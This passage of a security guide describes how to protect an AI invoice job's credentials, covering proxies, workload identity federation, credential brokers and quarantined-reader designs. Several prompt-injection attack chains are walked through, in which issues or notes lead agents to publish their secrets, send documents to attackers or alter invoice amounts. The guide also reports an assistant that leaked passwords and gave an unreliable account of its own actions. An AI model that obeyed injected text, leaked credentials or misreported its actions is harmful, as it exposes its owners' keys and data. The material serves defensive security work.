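A decrypting proxy can tie the model call to the company's account by replacing any key in the request with the company's own, so that an attacker's key never reaches the provider. The proxy should also refuse every operation except the model request, because some services accept a credential in more than one part of a request, and an upload interface that the job doesn't use is an unnecessary risk. The company can test the rule by opening a second account with the provider and sending a request through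 the proxy with that account's key. The rule has failed if anything appears in the second account.

None of the job's sandboxes needs to look up host names. A program that needs to reach the provider can give the host name to the proxy, which checks it against the list before looking up the address. The company should confirm that looking up an invented name inside the sandbox fails and that no query reaches the resolver. On Linux, cutting off the network may not be enough, because a program can sometimes reach the host's lookup service through a special file called a local socket. The sandbox should hide that file along with the host's folders.

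For the parser, the company should remove the network connection altogether instead of relying on an empty allowlist, which Anthropic's sandbox-runtime failed to enforce.

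## Credentials for reaching the model provider

In the redesigned invoice job, only the controller calls the model. It has to prove to the provider that the request comes from a paying customer, and so far it does this with a static key.

### What a thief can do with a provider key

The leaks through GitHub issues show that attackers can get hold of such keys. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports another case from August 2026, involving Anthropic's agent.

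Someone who steals a key can run up the bill and may also be able to read what the company has stored with the provider. Anthropic divides a customer's account into workspaces, each with its own files and limits. According to Anthropic's *WIF reference*, a workspace key can call every part of the interface, including those for uploaded files and agent sessions, except the administrative functions.

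Batch processing suits overnight jobs because a customer can submit many requests together and collect the answers later at half price. Anthropic's *Batch processing* says that any request made in a workspace can be used to view all of that workspace's batches, and that results stay available for 29 days. If the invoice company used batches every night, a thief could download the model's answers for about 58,000 invoices. The company can prevent this by deleting each batch once it has collected the results.

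Blocking customers from downloading files they uploaded themselves does little to protect those files if a key is stolen. Anthropic's *Files API* explains that any key with access to the workspace can use the files in a model request, so a thief could ask the model to copy out the text. If the customer has turned on Anthropic's audit feed, it records uploads, downloads and deletions, but not requests to list the files.

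OpenAI's projects work much like Anthropic's workspaces, and OpenAI has separate permissions for model calls, files, batches and other resources. A new key has full access by default, according to OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions*. Users can restrict their own keys. An unattended job's key should belong to a service account, which is an identity for a program instead of a person, but the dialog that creates keys doesn't show these controls for service accounts. The company running the job can at least limit the whole project to a list of approved models, according to OpenAI's *Admin APIs*, so that someone who steals the key can't choose the most expensive one.

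### Spending caps

Both providers let customers cap monthly spending. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which notify the customer but don't block requests, from hard limits, after which requests fail. A hard limit can cover one project or the whole organisation. OpenAI doesn't enforce it instantly, so the bill can go slightly over. Anthropic's *Workspaces* describes a monthly cap and alerts for each workspace, and batches may slightly exceed that cap too.

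A thief can reach the monthly spending cap in a day. The provider will then refuse the invoice job's requests too, until the next month begins or someone raises the cap. A low cap limits how much money the company can lose but makes it easier for a thief to stop the job.

Anthropic also lets customers limit how many tokens a workspace may use per minute, which can serve as a rough daily cap. Suppose each invoice takes 3,000 tokens of input and 300 of output. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so a night's 2,000 invoices would cost $36. With limits of 20,000 input and 3,000 output tokens a minute, the job would finish in about five hours, and the most anyone could spend on that model in a day would be:

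1,440 minutes × (20,000 × $4 + 3,000 × $20) ÷ 1,000,000 = about $200

The company would need similar limits for every other model in the workspace. Even then, a thief could submit batches, which have their own rate limits.

### Exchanging a signed statement for a short-lived token

Workload identity federation lets the company do without a static key. The platform that runs the job, such as a cloud service or GitHub Actions (GitHub's service for automated project jobs), vouches for it instead. An administrator first tells the provider which platform to trust, creates a service account for the job, and writes a rule linking the two. The exchange then works like this:

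1. The platform gives the job an identity token, a short-lived signed statement of what the job is. It names the issuer (the platform), the subject (the job) and the audience (the service that should accept the token), and it may include attributes such as a code repository and branch.
2. The job sends the identity token to the provider and names the service account it wants to use.
3. The provider checks the signature with the platform's public key. It also checks the issuer and expiry time, and compares the audience and other attributes with the rule.
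4. If everything matches, the provider returns an access token for the service account.
5. The job sends the access token with each model request and repeats the exchange before the token expires.

The audience check matters because a job may identify itself to several services. Without it, a service that received one of the job's identity tokens could present that token to the model provider and pose as the job.

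The rule should describe the job as exactly as possible. OpenAI's example rule requires a particular repository and its main branch. A rule that named only the repository would also accept a job running from an unreviewed branch. When a check fails, Anthropic returns the same error whatever the reason, so an outsider can't work out the rule by trial and error. The administrator can find the reason in the account's authentication history.

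As of November 2026, the rules for the two versions differ in several ways, according to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* and OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*.

| | Claude | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access token lifetime | 1 minute to 24 hours; default 1 hour, or 10 minutes in the setup wizard | At most 1 hour |
| Limit set by the identity token | Twice its remaining life, but never under 1 minute | Its remaining life |
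| Audience check | Optional | Required |
| Permissions | Model calls only, or everything a workspace key can do | Any subset of the service account's permissions |
| Administrative functions | Available to specially authorised accounts | Not available |
| Proof of identity | Identity token | Identity token or client certificate |

An identity token with ten minutes left can produce a Claude token that lasts 20 minutes or an OpenAI token that lasts ten. A federation rule can also limit a Claude token to model calls, so a thief can't use it to list the workspace's files. An OpenAI rule can narrow a service account's access.

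The example company's office server doesn't run on a platform that issues identity tokens. The company could run SPIRE, an open-source program that issues them, or move the job to a cloud machine. It should not store a permanent password on the server for obtaining identity tokens. Anthropic's *Authentication* warns that a long-lived secret earlier in the chain can undermine federation, since a thief who copied it could obtain identity tokens at will.

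### How long a stolen credential stays useful

If the company replaces its static key every 90 days and a thief copies it at a random moment, the key will work for another 45 days on average. If the thief can spend $200 a day, the average loss is $9,000. A one-hour token stolen at a random moment works for another 30 minutes on average, 1/2,160 as long.

Detecting a key's theft can matter more than replacing the key regularly. If the company replaces the key every T days and always revokes it d days after a theft, where d is at most T, a stolen key works for an average of d − d²/(2T) days.

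| Credential | Mean time left after theft | Mean loss at $200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Static key, replaced every 90 days | 45 days | $9,000 |
| Static key, replaced every 30 days | 15 days | $3,000 |
| Static key, replaced every 90 days, theft detected in 7 days | 6.7 days | About $1,350 |
| One-hour token | 30 minutes | About $4 |

The $200 daily cap is an assumption, and the last figure also assumes that per-minute limits hold the thief to an even rate of spending. With only a cap that resets each day, a thief could spend the full $200 in half an hour. Anthropic and OpenAI describe monthly caps, which make the static key's figures worse. With a monthly cap of $6,000, a thief who copied the key on 31 January and could use it for 45 days might spend the allowances for January, February and March, up to $18,000.

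A short token lifetime protects stored data much less, because half an hour is enough to download a month of batch results. Deleting old results and restricting the token to model calls protect that data better.

### When the thief is inside the job

The 30-minute average applies when the thief copies one access token and then loses contact with the job. Code that has taken over the controller can repeat the exchange as often as the controller can. If it gets in at invoice 40 and the run takes five hours, it can use the service account for nearly all of that time, and its last token may outlive the run. Still, once the code is gone and that token has expired, the thief has to break in again, whereas a stolen static key would work until the company replaced it.

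The identity token can be stolen too. By default, Anthropic accepts an identity token only once if it carries a unique ID, so a thief can't exchange a copy of a token the job has already used. If the thief uses the copy first, the job's own exchange fails and the authentication history records a reused token. That entry would be a useful warning of theft, although a faulty retry loop produces the same one. The single-use rule wouldn't stop a thief who can request new identity tokens from the platform.

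*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) showed how an outsider could do this by attacking Claude Code GitHub Actions, the add-on in which Microsoft later found that the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox. When a job has permission to request identity tokens, GitHub gives it two environment variables that contain the web address and bearer credential for the request. Anyone who has both can request a token in the job's name.

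The add-on normally ran only for people with permission to change the project, but it exempted GitHub Apps, which are automated accounts. Anyone can create an App and use it to open an issue in a public project. A prompt injection in the issue could make the agent publish its environment variables there, much as in the Gemini leak. The attacker could then obtain an identity token and exchange it at Anthropic's server for a GitHub token with write access to the project's code.

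The exchange here gave access to code, not a model, but federation with a model provider relies on the same kind of identity token. RyotaK reported the faulty permission check on 12 January 2026, Anthropic fixed it four days later, and the write-up appeared on 1 June. Anthropic used the add-on in the add-on's own project, so an attacker could have changed its source code and reached every project that depended on it.

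On 11 May, an attacker stole an identity token from the memory of a runner used by TanStack, a family of open-source web libraries, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-45321*. The attacker used the token to publish 84 malicious package versions in about six minutes. This incident did not involve a model provider, but it shows that a short token lifetime gives little protection against an automated attack, since even a token that expired after ten minutes would have lasted long enough.

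### A leftover key that overrides federation

A company can also set up federation correctly and keep using its static key without noticing, because the job still works. Anthropic's software library always looks for a key in an environment variable before it looks for the federation settings. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* warned that a leftover key "silently shadows federation". OpenAI's coding agent Codex instead gives federation priority if either of the two federation settings is present.

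Anthropic recommends setting up federation while the key is still in place, then removing the key from every place that supplies it. The status command in Anthropic's command-line tool shows which credential is in use. The administrator should run it inside the job, because a check on someone's laptop wouldn't show the server's environment variables. The last step is to delete the key in the Anthropic account, because until then a stolen copy or one in an old backup still works.

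### Credentials tied to a key or a device

A federated access token is still a bearer credential, which anyone holding it can use. A key-bound token works only for a client that can also prove it holds a particular private key. Two common ways to prove this are to use the key with a matching certificate when opening the encrypted connection, or to sign a short statement with the key for each request, a method called DPoP. In both cases, a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

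The private key can still be stolen if it is kept in an ordinary file. A security chip can store the key and sign requests with it without revealing it, which ties the credential to one machine. Code that has taken over the job could still use the chip to sign requests, but the attacker would lose access once the company removed that code.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents key-bound access tokens for server jobs. OpenAI comes closer by letting a job identify itself with a client certificate, after which each model request must include both the access token and an accepted certificate. But OpenAI checks the two separately and states that the token "isn't certificate-bound", so a thief could use a stolen token with another certificate that the customer's account accepts. A company that chooses this route should test whether the token also works at OpenAI's ordinary address without a certificate.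 OpenAI also doesn't check whether the certificate's issuer has revoked it, so a customer who loses a certificate has to block it in the OpenAI account.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is for apps on Apple devices, so an overnight job on a server can't use it. Apple's App Attest service confirms that an installed app is genuine, and Anthropic then gives the device a one-hour token that can only make model calls.

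For the invoice company, an IP allowlist is a simpler substitute. Like GitHub, both providers can reject credentials sent from unapproved network addresses, and an office server's public address rarely changes. The allowlist wouldn't stop hostile code from using the credentials if it ran on the server or on another office computer that shares its public address.

### Setting up the invoice job's account

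The job should have a service account that nothing else uses. *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* states that Anthropic records every exchange and request against the service account, so a separate account makes the job's logs much easier to read. The company running the job can also shut the account off without breaking another program, which makes people less hesitant to do so in an emergency.

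Testing needs its own service account in a separate workspace or project. Developers tend to give test programs looser rules, and a test job in the production workspace could read real suppliers' files. The company should keep real invoices out of Anthropic's default workspace because every service account can use it.

The production rule should name only this job, limit the token to model calls and keep the ten-minute token lifetime that the wizard sets. Anthropic's description of this permission doesn't list batches, so a company that wants the half-price batch rate should test whether batches still work. The controller's identity token needs the same protection as a key, so it must also stay out of the parser's sandbox.

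The invoice job costs about $36 a night, or $1,080 a month, so a monthly cap of $1,500 would leave some room for busy periods. It would also limit a thief to $1,500 a month, compared with $6,000 at $200 a day. Spending alerts should go to someone who will act on them, but several days of theft can go unnoticed in a monthly total. A small program could compare the daily usage figures Anthropic provides with the expected $36 and flag any request made outside the job's hours. Either check should produce few false alarms because the job follows the same routine every night.

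The company should also practise revoking the job's access before it has to. Anthropic lets an administrator disable a static key and re-enable it later, so a drill at a quiet time causes little disruption. With federation, the administrator should disable the rule, confirm that the job can't obtain a new token, and time how long an existing token keeps working. Changes to a user's role at OpenAI can take up to 30 minutes to apply, which is about the average time left on a one-hour token when it is stolen. The drill must include a request made with the old credential, because revocation can fail without anyone noticing, as happened to the makers of the coding agent Cline in February 2026.

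## Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Revoking a key makes every copy useless, but until then any copy can leak, and the company may not know how many exist. In the redesigned invoice job, the parser has no credentials, but the controller still has the mailbox token, the provider token and the ledger login. The controller also handles text from strangers' files, so a flaw in it could expose all three. The company can reduce this risk with a credential broker, a trusted program outside the sandbox that adds the real credential to approved requests. The controller could then run in its own sandbox without holding any credentials.

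### Where a secret gets copied

Kenney and colleagues describe how a secret spreads once someone pastes it into a prompt or writes it into a tool's settings. If a developer at the invoice company put the ledger login in the model's instructions so that the model could write ledger requests itself, the login could end up in at least six places.

| Copy | How it gets there | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
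| Environment variable | The operating system passes it to the program at start-up | Any code in the process, and any program it starts |
| Prompt | The program sends the login with its instructions | The provider, and anyone who gets the model to repeat it |
| Conversation history | The program saves the exchange for later review | Anyone who can open the saved files |
| Log | The program records each request in full | Support staff and any outside logging service |
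| Generated code | The model writes a script that contains the login | Everyone who can read the script |
| Error message | A failed request prints its own contents | Whoever receives the error |

The healthcare company in *Caging the Agents* found 12 API keys in one agent's shell start-up file, which sets environment variables each time a command line opens. Another agent stored all its credentials in a file that every account on the machine could read. Radware's *The New .env* looked for keys in the standing instructions that developers write for coding agents and publish with their projects. In two-thirds of the projects that leaked a credential this way, the key appeared nowhere else in the documentation, so a search of the usual files would have missed it.

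The operator of an AI agent product had left a debugging option on, and SRLabs found that a request without a login produced an error page listing the program's environment variables. These included administrator credentials, which gave the researchers access to a system with millions of employee accounts.

Putting a secret in a prompt also sends it outside the company. From July to November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to popular AI services. Each contained fake AWS keys, passwords or addresses that existed nowhere else, so anyone who used one must have seen the prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports breaches at three providers and says that some services ignored a setting meant to stop them from retaining data. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Dragos* that none of the three knew about the intruders until Dragos got in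 touch, although the earliest breach dated from mid-July. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many providers, then removed three providers and said it had not been compromised itself.

Attackers can use a leaked credential before anyone has time to react. rud.is (2026) describes a honeypot, a decoy for attackers, that gave out fake AWS credentials. Ten seconds after the honeypot issued one set, the thief's machine tried it 19 times on Amazon's paid model service.

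### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also leak a secret by mistake. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's variables and leaked working passwords. According to its own account, the assistant leaked production passwords and personnel-system tokens after reading whole configuration files in ten sessions.

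The story probably came from a vendor. TechRadar published it with a tag for AI Scout, a product of the security company NordLayer. *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) had covered the product a month earlier. The assistant's confession is also weak evidence, because models can give inaccurate accounts of their past actions. Confirming the details would require logs.

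The mechanism is plausible, though. When an agent runs a command that prints a settings file, the whole file goes into the model's context, even if the agent needed only one line. The program then sends it to the provider with the next request and may save it in the conversation history.

The evidence for a similar leak in Claude Code is better. TechTalks' *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)* explains that when a developer chooses to always allow a shell command, the tool writes the exact command to a settings file in the project folder. Any password in the command is saved too, and becomes public if the developer publishes the folder. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public projects, and another 1,160 in old versions of projects,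 shared settings and saved agent conversations.

GitGuardian, which sells a secret scanner, reports that 3.2% of code changes made with Claude Code's help leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. The company cautions against blaming the tool for the difference, and Claude Code users may well work on different kinds of projects. Text scanners also miss secrets in pictures. Glow's *PixelLeak* found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on public GitHub pages, where coding agents had posted screenshots of unreleased work.

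Telling an agent to keep secrets private doesn't reliably stop it from leaking them. In Okta's *Phishing the agent*, agents built on different models sometimes revealed secrets from their prompts or configuration files and sometimes refused. A model can't repeat a key it has never received, which is the main argument for a broker.

### How a credential broker works

Suppose the controller runs in a sandbox and needs to call the model.

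1. The owner gives the real credential to the broker and gives the sandbox a placeholder, a meaningless string.
2. The controller sends a model request with the placeholder where the credential would normally go.
3. The broker checks that the destination is on the list for that credential.
4. If it is, the broker replaces the placeholder with the real credential. Otherwise the credential stays where it is.
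5. The broker forwards the request over an encrypted connection and returns the response.
6. The broker logs the time, the destination and its decision, but not the credential.

Kenney and colleagues recommend removing authorisation headers, cookies and signed URLs from the broker's log, because logging outgoing requests in full would create another copy of every key.

Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents, has a broker of this kind. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes it as a proxy on the host computer that intercepts requests from the sandbox. The owner normally stores each key in the operating system's keychain, and the sandbox contains only a placeholder such as "proxy-managed". The proxy adds the real key to encrypted requests but forwards unencrypted ones without it, because anyone on the network path could read them.

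The list of destinations can be broader than an owner expects. Docker's built-in setting for GitHub sends the credential to six hosts, including gist.github.com, where users publish snippets of text. Security also depends on matching destinations correctly, as the flaw described earlier in Docker's destination check shows.

#### Where the placeholder may appear

The broker must also control where in a request it inserts the key. The August 2026 version of Docker's *Manage credentials* said that for custom secrets, an experimental feature, the proxy replaced the placeholder anywhere in a request to an approved host. A hijacked agent could have published the key by posting a public comment containing the placeholder, which the proxy would have replaced with the real key.

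Docker now replaces the placeholder only in chosen headers (the labelled lines at the start of a web request), never in the body. This prevents the key from leaking through a comment. A service may still repeat a request's headers in an error message, so for custom secrets the proxy searches each response for the key and masks it before passing the response to the sandbox.

The search covers the original key and three common encodings. Docker warns that it misses keys that the service has split across several fields and anything sent over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open for messages in both directions. The proxy also rejects partial responses, presumably because a program could use them to fetch a key in pieces that the filter wouldn't recognise. The filter has the same weakness as Rahman and Kim's output filter, which missed a token in any form they hadn't anticipated. But here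 the filter is a second line of defence, because the approved service would first have to repeat the key.

#### Running the broker unattended

Docker's product is designed for a person to be present the first time a third-party add-on requests a credential. If nobody can respond, the sandbox starts without the credential. If the add-on marks that credential as required, Docker's command-line tool prints a warning but still creates the sandbox. This is a safe way to fail, but an invoice job could run all night without being able to reach the provider. The owner should approve the credential in advance and have the job stop if a test request fails.

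Servers often have no desktop keychain. On a Linux machine without one, Docker stores the secrets in a file that any program with read permission can open. The invoice company should run the broker under its own user account so the parser, the controller and any tool outside the sandbox can't read that file.

### A key that stays readable

Some programs need a credential inside the sandbox before they can connect to anything else. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes an example in which customers let an OpenAI agent work on their own machines. The executor, which runs the agent's commands, needs an environment key to connect the machine to OpenAI, and code that the agent writes can read this key.

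OpenAI limits the damage from theft by restricting the key to connecting environments. A thief can't use it to call a model or read stored files, but could presumably connect their own machine, so the customer should still revoke the stolen key. The application key, which can start agent sessions and call the model, stays outside the environment.

OpenAI recommends a broker for other companies' credentials. It also points out that keeping a key in a secrets manager doesn't help if the customer copies it into the environment at start-up. The agent's code can read that copy as easily as one in an ordinary file.

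### Testing Corvic's vault

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker that keeps the credentials for each outside service in a record called a connector. Code in the sandbox names the connector, and the vault adds the credential to requests to that connector's host. All five authors work for Corvic, which makes the product.

They ran two experiments from inside the sandbox, each with a single connector, and wrote down the expected result of every probe beforehand. In the first, the sandbox had a connector to FRED, an economic database, and the code mainly searched for exposed credentials. It looked through environment variables, likely file locations and cloud metadata services. It also sent requests to three echo services, which return whatever they receive, to see whether the vault had attached a key to a request for the wrong host.

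In the second experiment, the code used a GitHub connector to request the signed-in user's details without supplying a credential. GitHub returned them, so the vault must have added one. This success makes the leak test results more informative, because a sandbox with no working connection could have passed every one of those tests.

The researchers scored 16 probes in seven domains: adding credentials for the right host, the process environment, mounted files, disclosure to other hosts, visibility to the calling code, cloud metadata and the working GitHub connection. All 16 gave the expected security result. The sandbox's 20 environment variables contained no recognisable secret, the echo services received no credential, and OpenAI's server reported that the request it received had none.

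FRED rejected the connector's request because the vault was configured to send the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the web address. No key leaked, and the researchers scored this as a functional failure, separate from the security probes. In an unattended job, such an error could still lose a night's work.

Sixteen probes are too few to estimate how often the vault fails. Kenney and colleagues did not test:

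- redirects from an approved host to another address
- DNS rebinding
- theft of a token while the vault renews it
- connections kept open by the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools
- tools that control a browser
- an approved host that an attacker has taken over

They also didn't verify how the vault encrypts and stores keys, separates customers, limits administrators' access or deletes credentials, or whether its logs are complete. Redirects seem the most urgent gap, because a broker that followed one without removing the credential would send the key to an unapproved host. The echo services were also unapproved, so the experiments don't show what happens when an approved service repeats the key in its response.

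### What a broker leaves unsolved

Code that takes over a job behind a broker can still make any request the broker approves. In *Caging the Agents*, for example, a proxy runs beside each agent and holds its keys. An attacker who compromises the agent can use the proxy but does not get the keys. The proxy limits the rate, destination and size of requests, and the attacker loses access when the company stops the agent.

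Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding a vault. They rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two.

| Threat | Without a vault | With a vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection in outside content | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong host | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the running program's surroundings | 20 | 4 |
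| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

These are the vendor's own judgements, not measurements, and multiplying them makes them look more precise than they are, but their order is reasonable. A vault greatly reduces the ways to steal a key but does little about a key with too many permissions, because a hijacked job can still use those permissions through the vault. In the invoice job, a broker with a full ledger login would add it to a request to change a supplier's bank account, just as it would to a request to book €1,840.

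The company can first reduce the problem by giving the broker a ledger login that can only create entries. If a service offers only broad permissions, as many do, the broker has to check more than a request's destination.

### Approving actions instead of hosts

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that approves particular actions. It starts from the capability, Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. An agent asks the broker for permission to perform one kind of action, and the broker returns a handle that works only in that agent's session. The handle specifies the host, the path, the method (such as reading or submitting data) and the form of the request's body.

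For the invoice job, a handle might allow only new ledger entries, each with a supplier number, an invoice number, a date, an amount and a currency. The broker would refuse a request to change a bank account because such a request uses a different path and fields. It would also refuse a copy of an old request, since each use needs a new sequence number, a fresh random value and a recent timestamp. A limit of 2,000 uses a night would stop a hijacked controller from posting thousands of extra entries.

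CapSeal restricts SSH logins more tightly than Docker does. By default, Docker can let programs in the sandbox have the host sign SSH logins. The programs can't copy the private key, but hostile code could still use the key to log in to any machine that the network rules allow. CapSeal's broker instead checks the remote machine's identity, then runs an approved type of command itself.

Jin and colleagues built a working prototype of CapSeal and compared it with two systems that gave the agent the secret directly. When a prompt asked for an API key, both of those systems leaked it every time and CapSeal never did. No system leaked an SSH key or allowed an unauthorised action in any trial. The test therefore supports the claim that keeping a key away from an agent prevents leaks, but it gives no evidence that checking whole actions prevents misuse, because the systems without those checks also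 allowed no unauthorised actions.

The delay from CapSeal is negligible. It added a median of 0.149 ms to a web request on a local network. At four requests per invoice, the invoice job's nightly run would take about 1.2 seconds longer.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) addresses jobs in which a main agent hands part of its work to a helper agent. Agents commonly pass on the same bearer credential, so the helper can do everything the main agent can. The paper's broker instead issues a new, short-lived token for each handover. The token covers only the helper's task and works only for that helper. The broker checks it on every tool call, without using a model.

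The reference version is about 160 lines of Python. It withstood 11 attacks on its design, such as removing a restriction from a token, and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. The forgery result is only weak evidence of security, because random guesses at a modern signature practically never succeed. In 2,000 simulated handovers, a compromised helper could perform an average of 1.5 actions with the broker and all 8,100 without it. The 1.5 is the average size of the tasks in the simulation, so a real helper with a broad task could do much more.

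| Design | Built | Measured | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenney and colleagues' vault | Commercial product | 16 probes for exposed credentials | Safety of redirects, or of an approved host that an attacker controls |
| Jin and colleagues' CapSeal | Prototype for web requests and SSH | API key leaks, unauthorised use and delay | That checking actions reduces misuse |
| Dantuluri and Sundi's broker | Reference version, not released | Forged tokens, 11 design attacks and simulated handovers | Performance with a live model or inside an agent framework |

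Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, but their results come from the reference version. They report one successful attack, in which an attacker who poses as the helper by presenting its workload identity can use a stolen token. The helper's identity credentials therefore need as much protection as any other key.

A broker that checks every field of a request can still miss a changed value. For example, a prompt injection that changes €1,840 to €18,400 produces a request with the same form as the real one. To detect the change, the broker needs information from outside the request, such as the purchase order.

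### The broker as a target

A broker that holds all the keys gives an attacker one place to steal them from. Jin and colleagues call theirs a "high-value target" and assume that nobody has administrator access to the machine it runs on. They propose moving the broker's secrets into protected hardware, but the prototype doesn't do that.

A model gateway, which gives a company's programs a single address for several model providers, has the same weakness because it usually holds a key for each provider. The security newsletter tl;dr sec lists LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, among the packages that attackers compromised in a campaign called TeamPCP. Jin and colleagues also cite the compromise. Malicious code in a gateway package would run with the gateway's permissions on every server that installed it, so it could read the provider keys there. The compromise is therefore a serious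 precedent, but it doesn't establish how many gateways lost their keys.

The same software can be part of a security product. Dantuluri and Sundi say VotalAI builds its gateway on components such as LiteLLM. They don't say the compromise affected the product, but a company choosing a broker should ask which components it contains and how quickly the vendor replaces a bad one.

Hosted services have had breaches too. In June 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for their applications, and advised affected customers to replace them. Kenney and colleagues caution that the disclosure doesn't prove the intruders took or used every secret. According to NHIMG, a file-path flaw at Smithery.ai, which hosts tools for agents, exposed tokens that allowed code to run on more than 3,000 servers.

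A broker can also let code escape the sandbox. Docker's proxy can fetch a credential by running a helper command on the host. If the sandbox could write to the folder that holds the helper, hostile code could replace the helper, and the proxy would run the replacement with the host's permissions. Docker tells users to keep helpers, and any files they load, outside folders that the sandbox can change.

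A broker is still worth using, because a small program with one purpose is easier to protect than a controller that handles strangers' text all night. The invoice company should keep the broker on a separate machine if it can, give it only this job's three credentials, and let only the controller connect to it. With federation, the broker can also obtain short-lived provider tokens, which leaves less to steal. The company should check updates before installing them, since a broker that updates itself would also install a malicious release.

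The company could also plant a fake credential beside the real ones. tl;dr sec describes a free tool from the security company Tracebit that does this on software-project runners and raises an alert when someone uses the fake credential. The tool's developer tested it against the TeamPCP campaign. No legitimate program has a reason to use the fake credential, so even one attempt should be enough reason for the company to shut off the broker and replace the real ones.

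## Separating the model that reads from the program that acts

A broker can check every field of a request and still pass on a request that a stranger's text caused. The company can weaken that influence by splitting the work between a model and a separate program. The model, called a quarantined reader, reads the untrusted text and extracts the facts from each invoice. It has no tools or secrets and can return only answers of a fixed form. The program never sees the invoice and decides what to do with the extracted facts. Training and filters can't guarantee that the reader will resist a prompt injection, so the design must remain secure even when the reader follows one.

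### From two models to CaMeL

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads emails and web pages and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes work between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, the controller stores it as VAR2, and the privileged model sends a command to display VAR2. The privileged model receives only the names, so it can't follow an instruction in the email or the summary. Willison allowed one exception, which is that if the quarantined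 model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check the choice and pass it to the privileged model.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In one example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. An injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, so the assistant follows the original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

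DeepMind's answer was CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"). Its privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, without seeing any untrusted data. A special interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it. Any value computed from an untrusted value is also untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the owner's policy. The interpreter could refuse to send the document to an address taken from the notes, or ask the user first. In an unattended job, nobody is there to ask, so the interpreter would have to refuse or set the task aside.

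The invoice job can use a simpler version without a privileged model, because its steps are the same every night and a programmer can write them once.

### One invoice through the reader

Suppose the company gives each of its 500 suppliers a number and asks them to print it on their invoices. Inside its sandbox, the parser extracts the text of the packaging supplier's invoice. The controller then starts a new conversation with the reader and sends it the text with a fixed request for four values.

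| Field | Permitted values | Packaging invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A whole number from 1 to 500 | 217 |
| Amount | A whole number of cents from 1 to 10,000,000 | 184,000 |
| Date | One of the last 365 days | 12 days ago |
| Currency | Euro, dollar or pound | Euro |

Many providers can force a model's answer into such a form, but the controller should still check every value. If all four are valid, the controller builds the ledger entry from them and writes any description itself. It looks up the bank account in the supplier's record. The form has no field for the account, so the reader can't supply a new one.

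If any value is missing or out of range, the controller discards the whole answer and sets the invoice aside for a clerk. It shouldn't copy the rejected answer into a log that another model reads, because the answer could contain the attacker's instructions.

Each invoice needs a new conversation for the same reason that each file needs a new sandbox. If one conversation covered all 2,000 invoices, an injection in invoice 40 could change how the model read the rest. The company should also switch off any tools that the provider runs, such as web search, because a model that can fetch pages can send data out.

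In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) apply the same principle to agents in which a model, not ordinary code, decides what to do. They let only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list pass from the reading model to the privileged model. They exclude free text because it can contain an instruction, and they keep lists of values short because a long list of numbers could spell out a message. A single whole number also needs a size limit, because with unlimited digits it can encode a text of any length.

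The printed invoice number is awkward because each supplier uses its own format of letters and digits. The company could leave the number in the stored PDF and identify each entry by the controller's message number. It would then need another way to detect duplicates, such as comparing the supplier, amount and date.

### How much a fixed answer can carry

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A string of n bits can distinguish 2^n cases, so an answer chosen from k options carries at most log2 k bits, however the injection is written.

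In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) use this bound in a system they built at Amazon to run AI agents. In their example, an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can write. A program gives each report to a fresh model that has no permissions and asks whether the report describes a particular kind of fault. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats any other reply, a failure or a timeout as "unclear". Each report can therefore pass at most log2 3, about 1.58 bits, to the agent that acts, provided the call's timing and failures reveal nothing more.

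For answers with several fields, the numbers of options multiply and the bits add up:

log2(500 × 10,000,000 × 365 × 3) = log2(5,475,000,000,000) ≈ 42.3 bits

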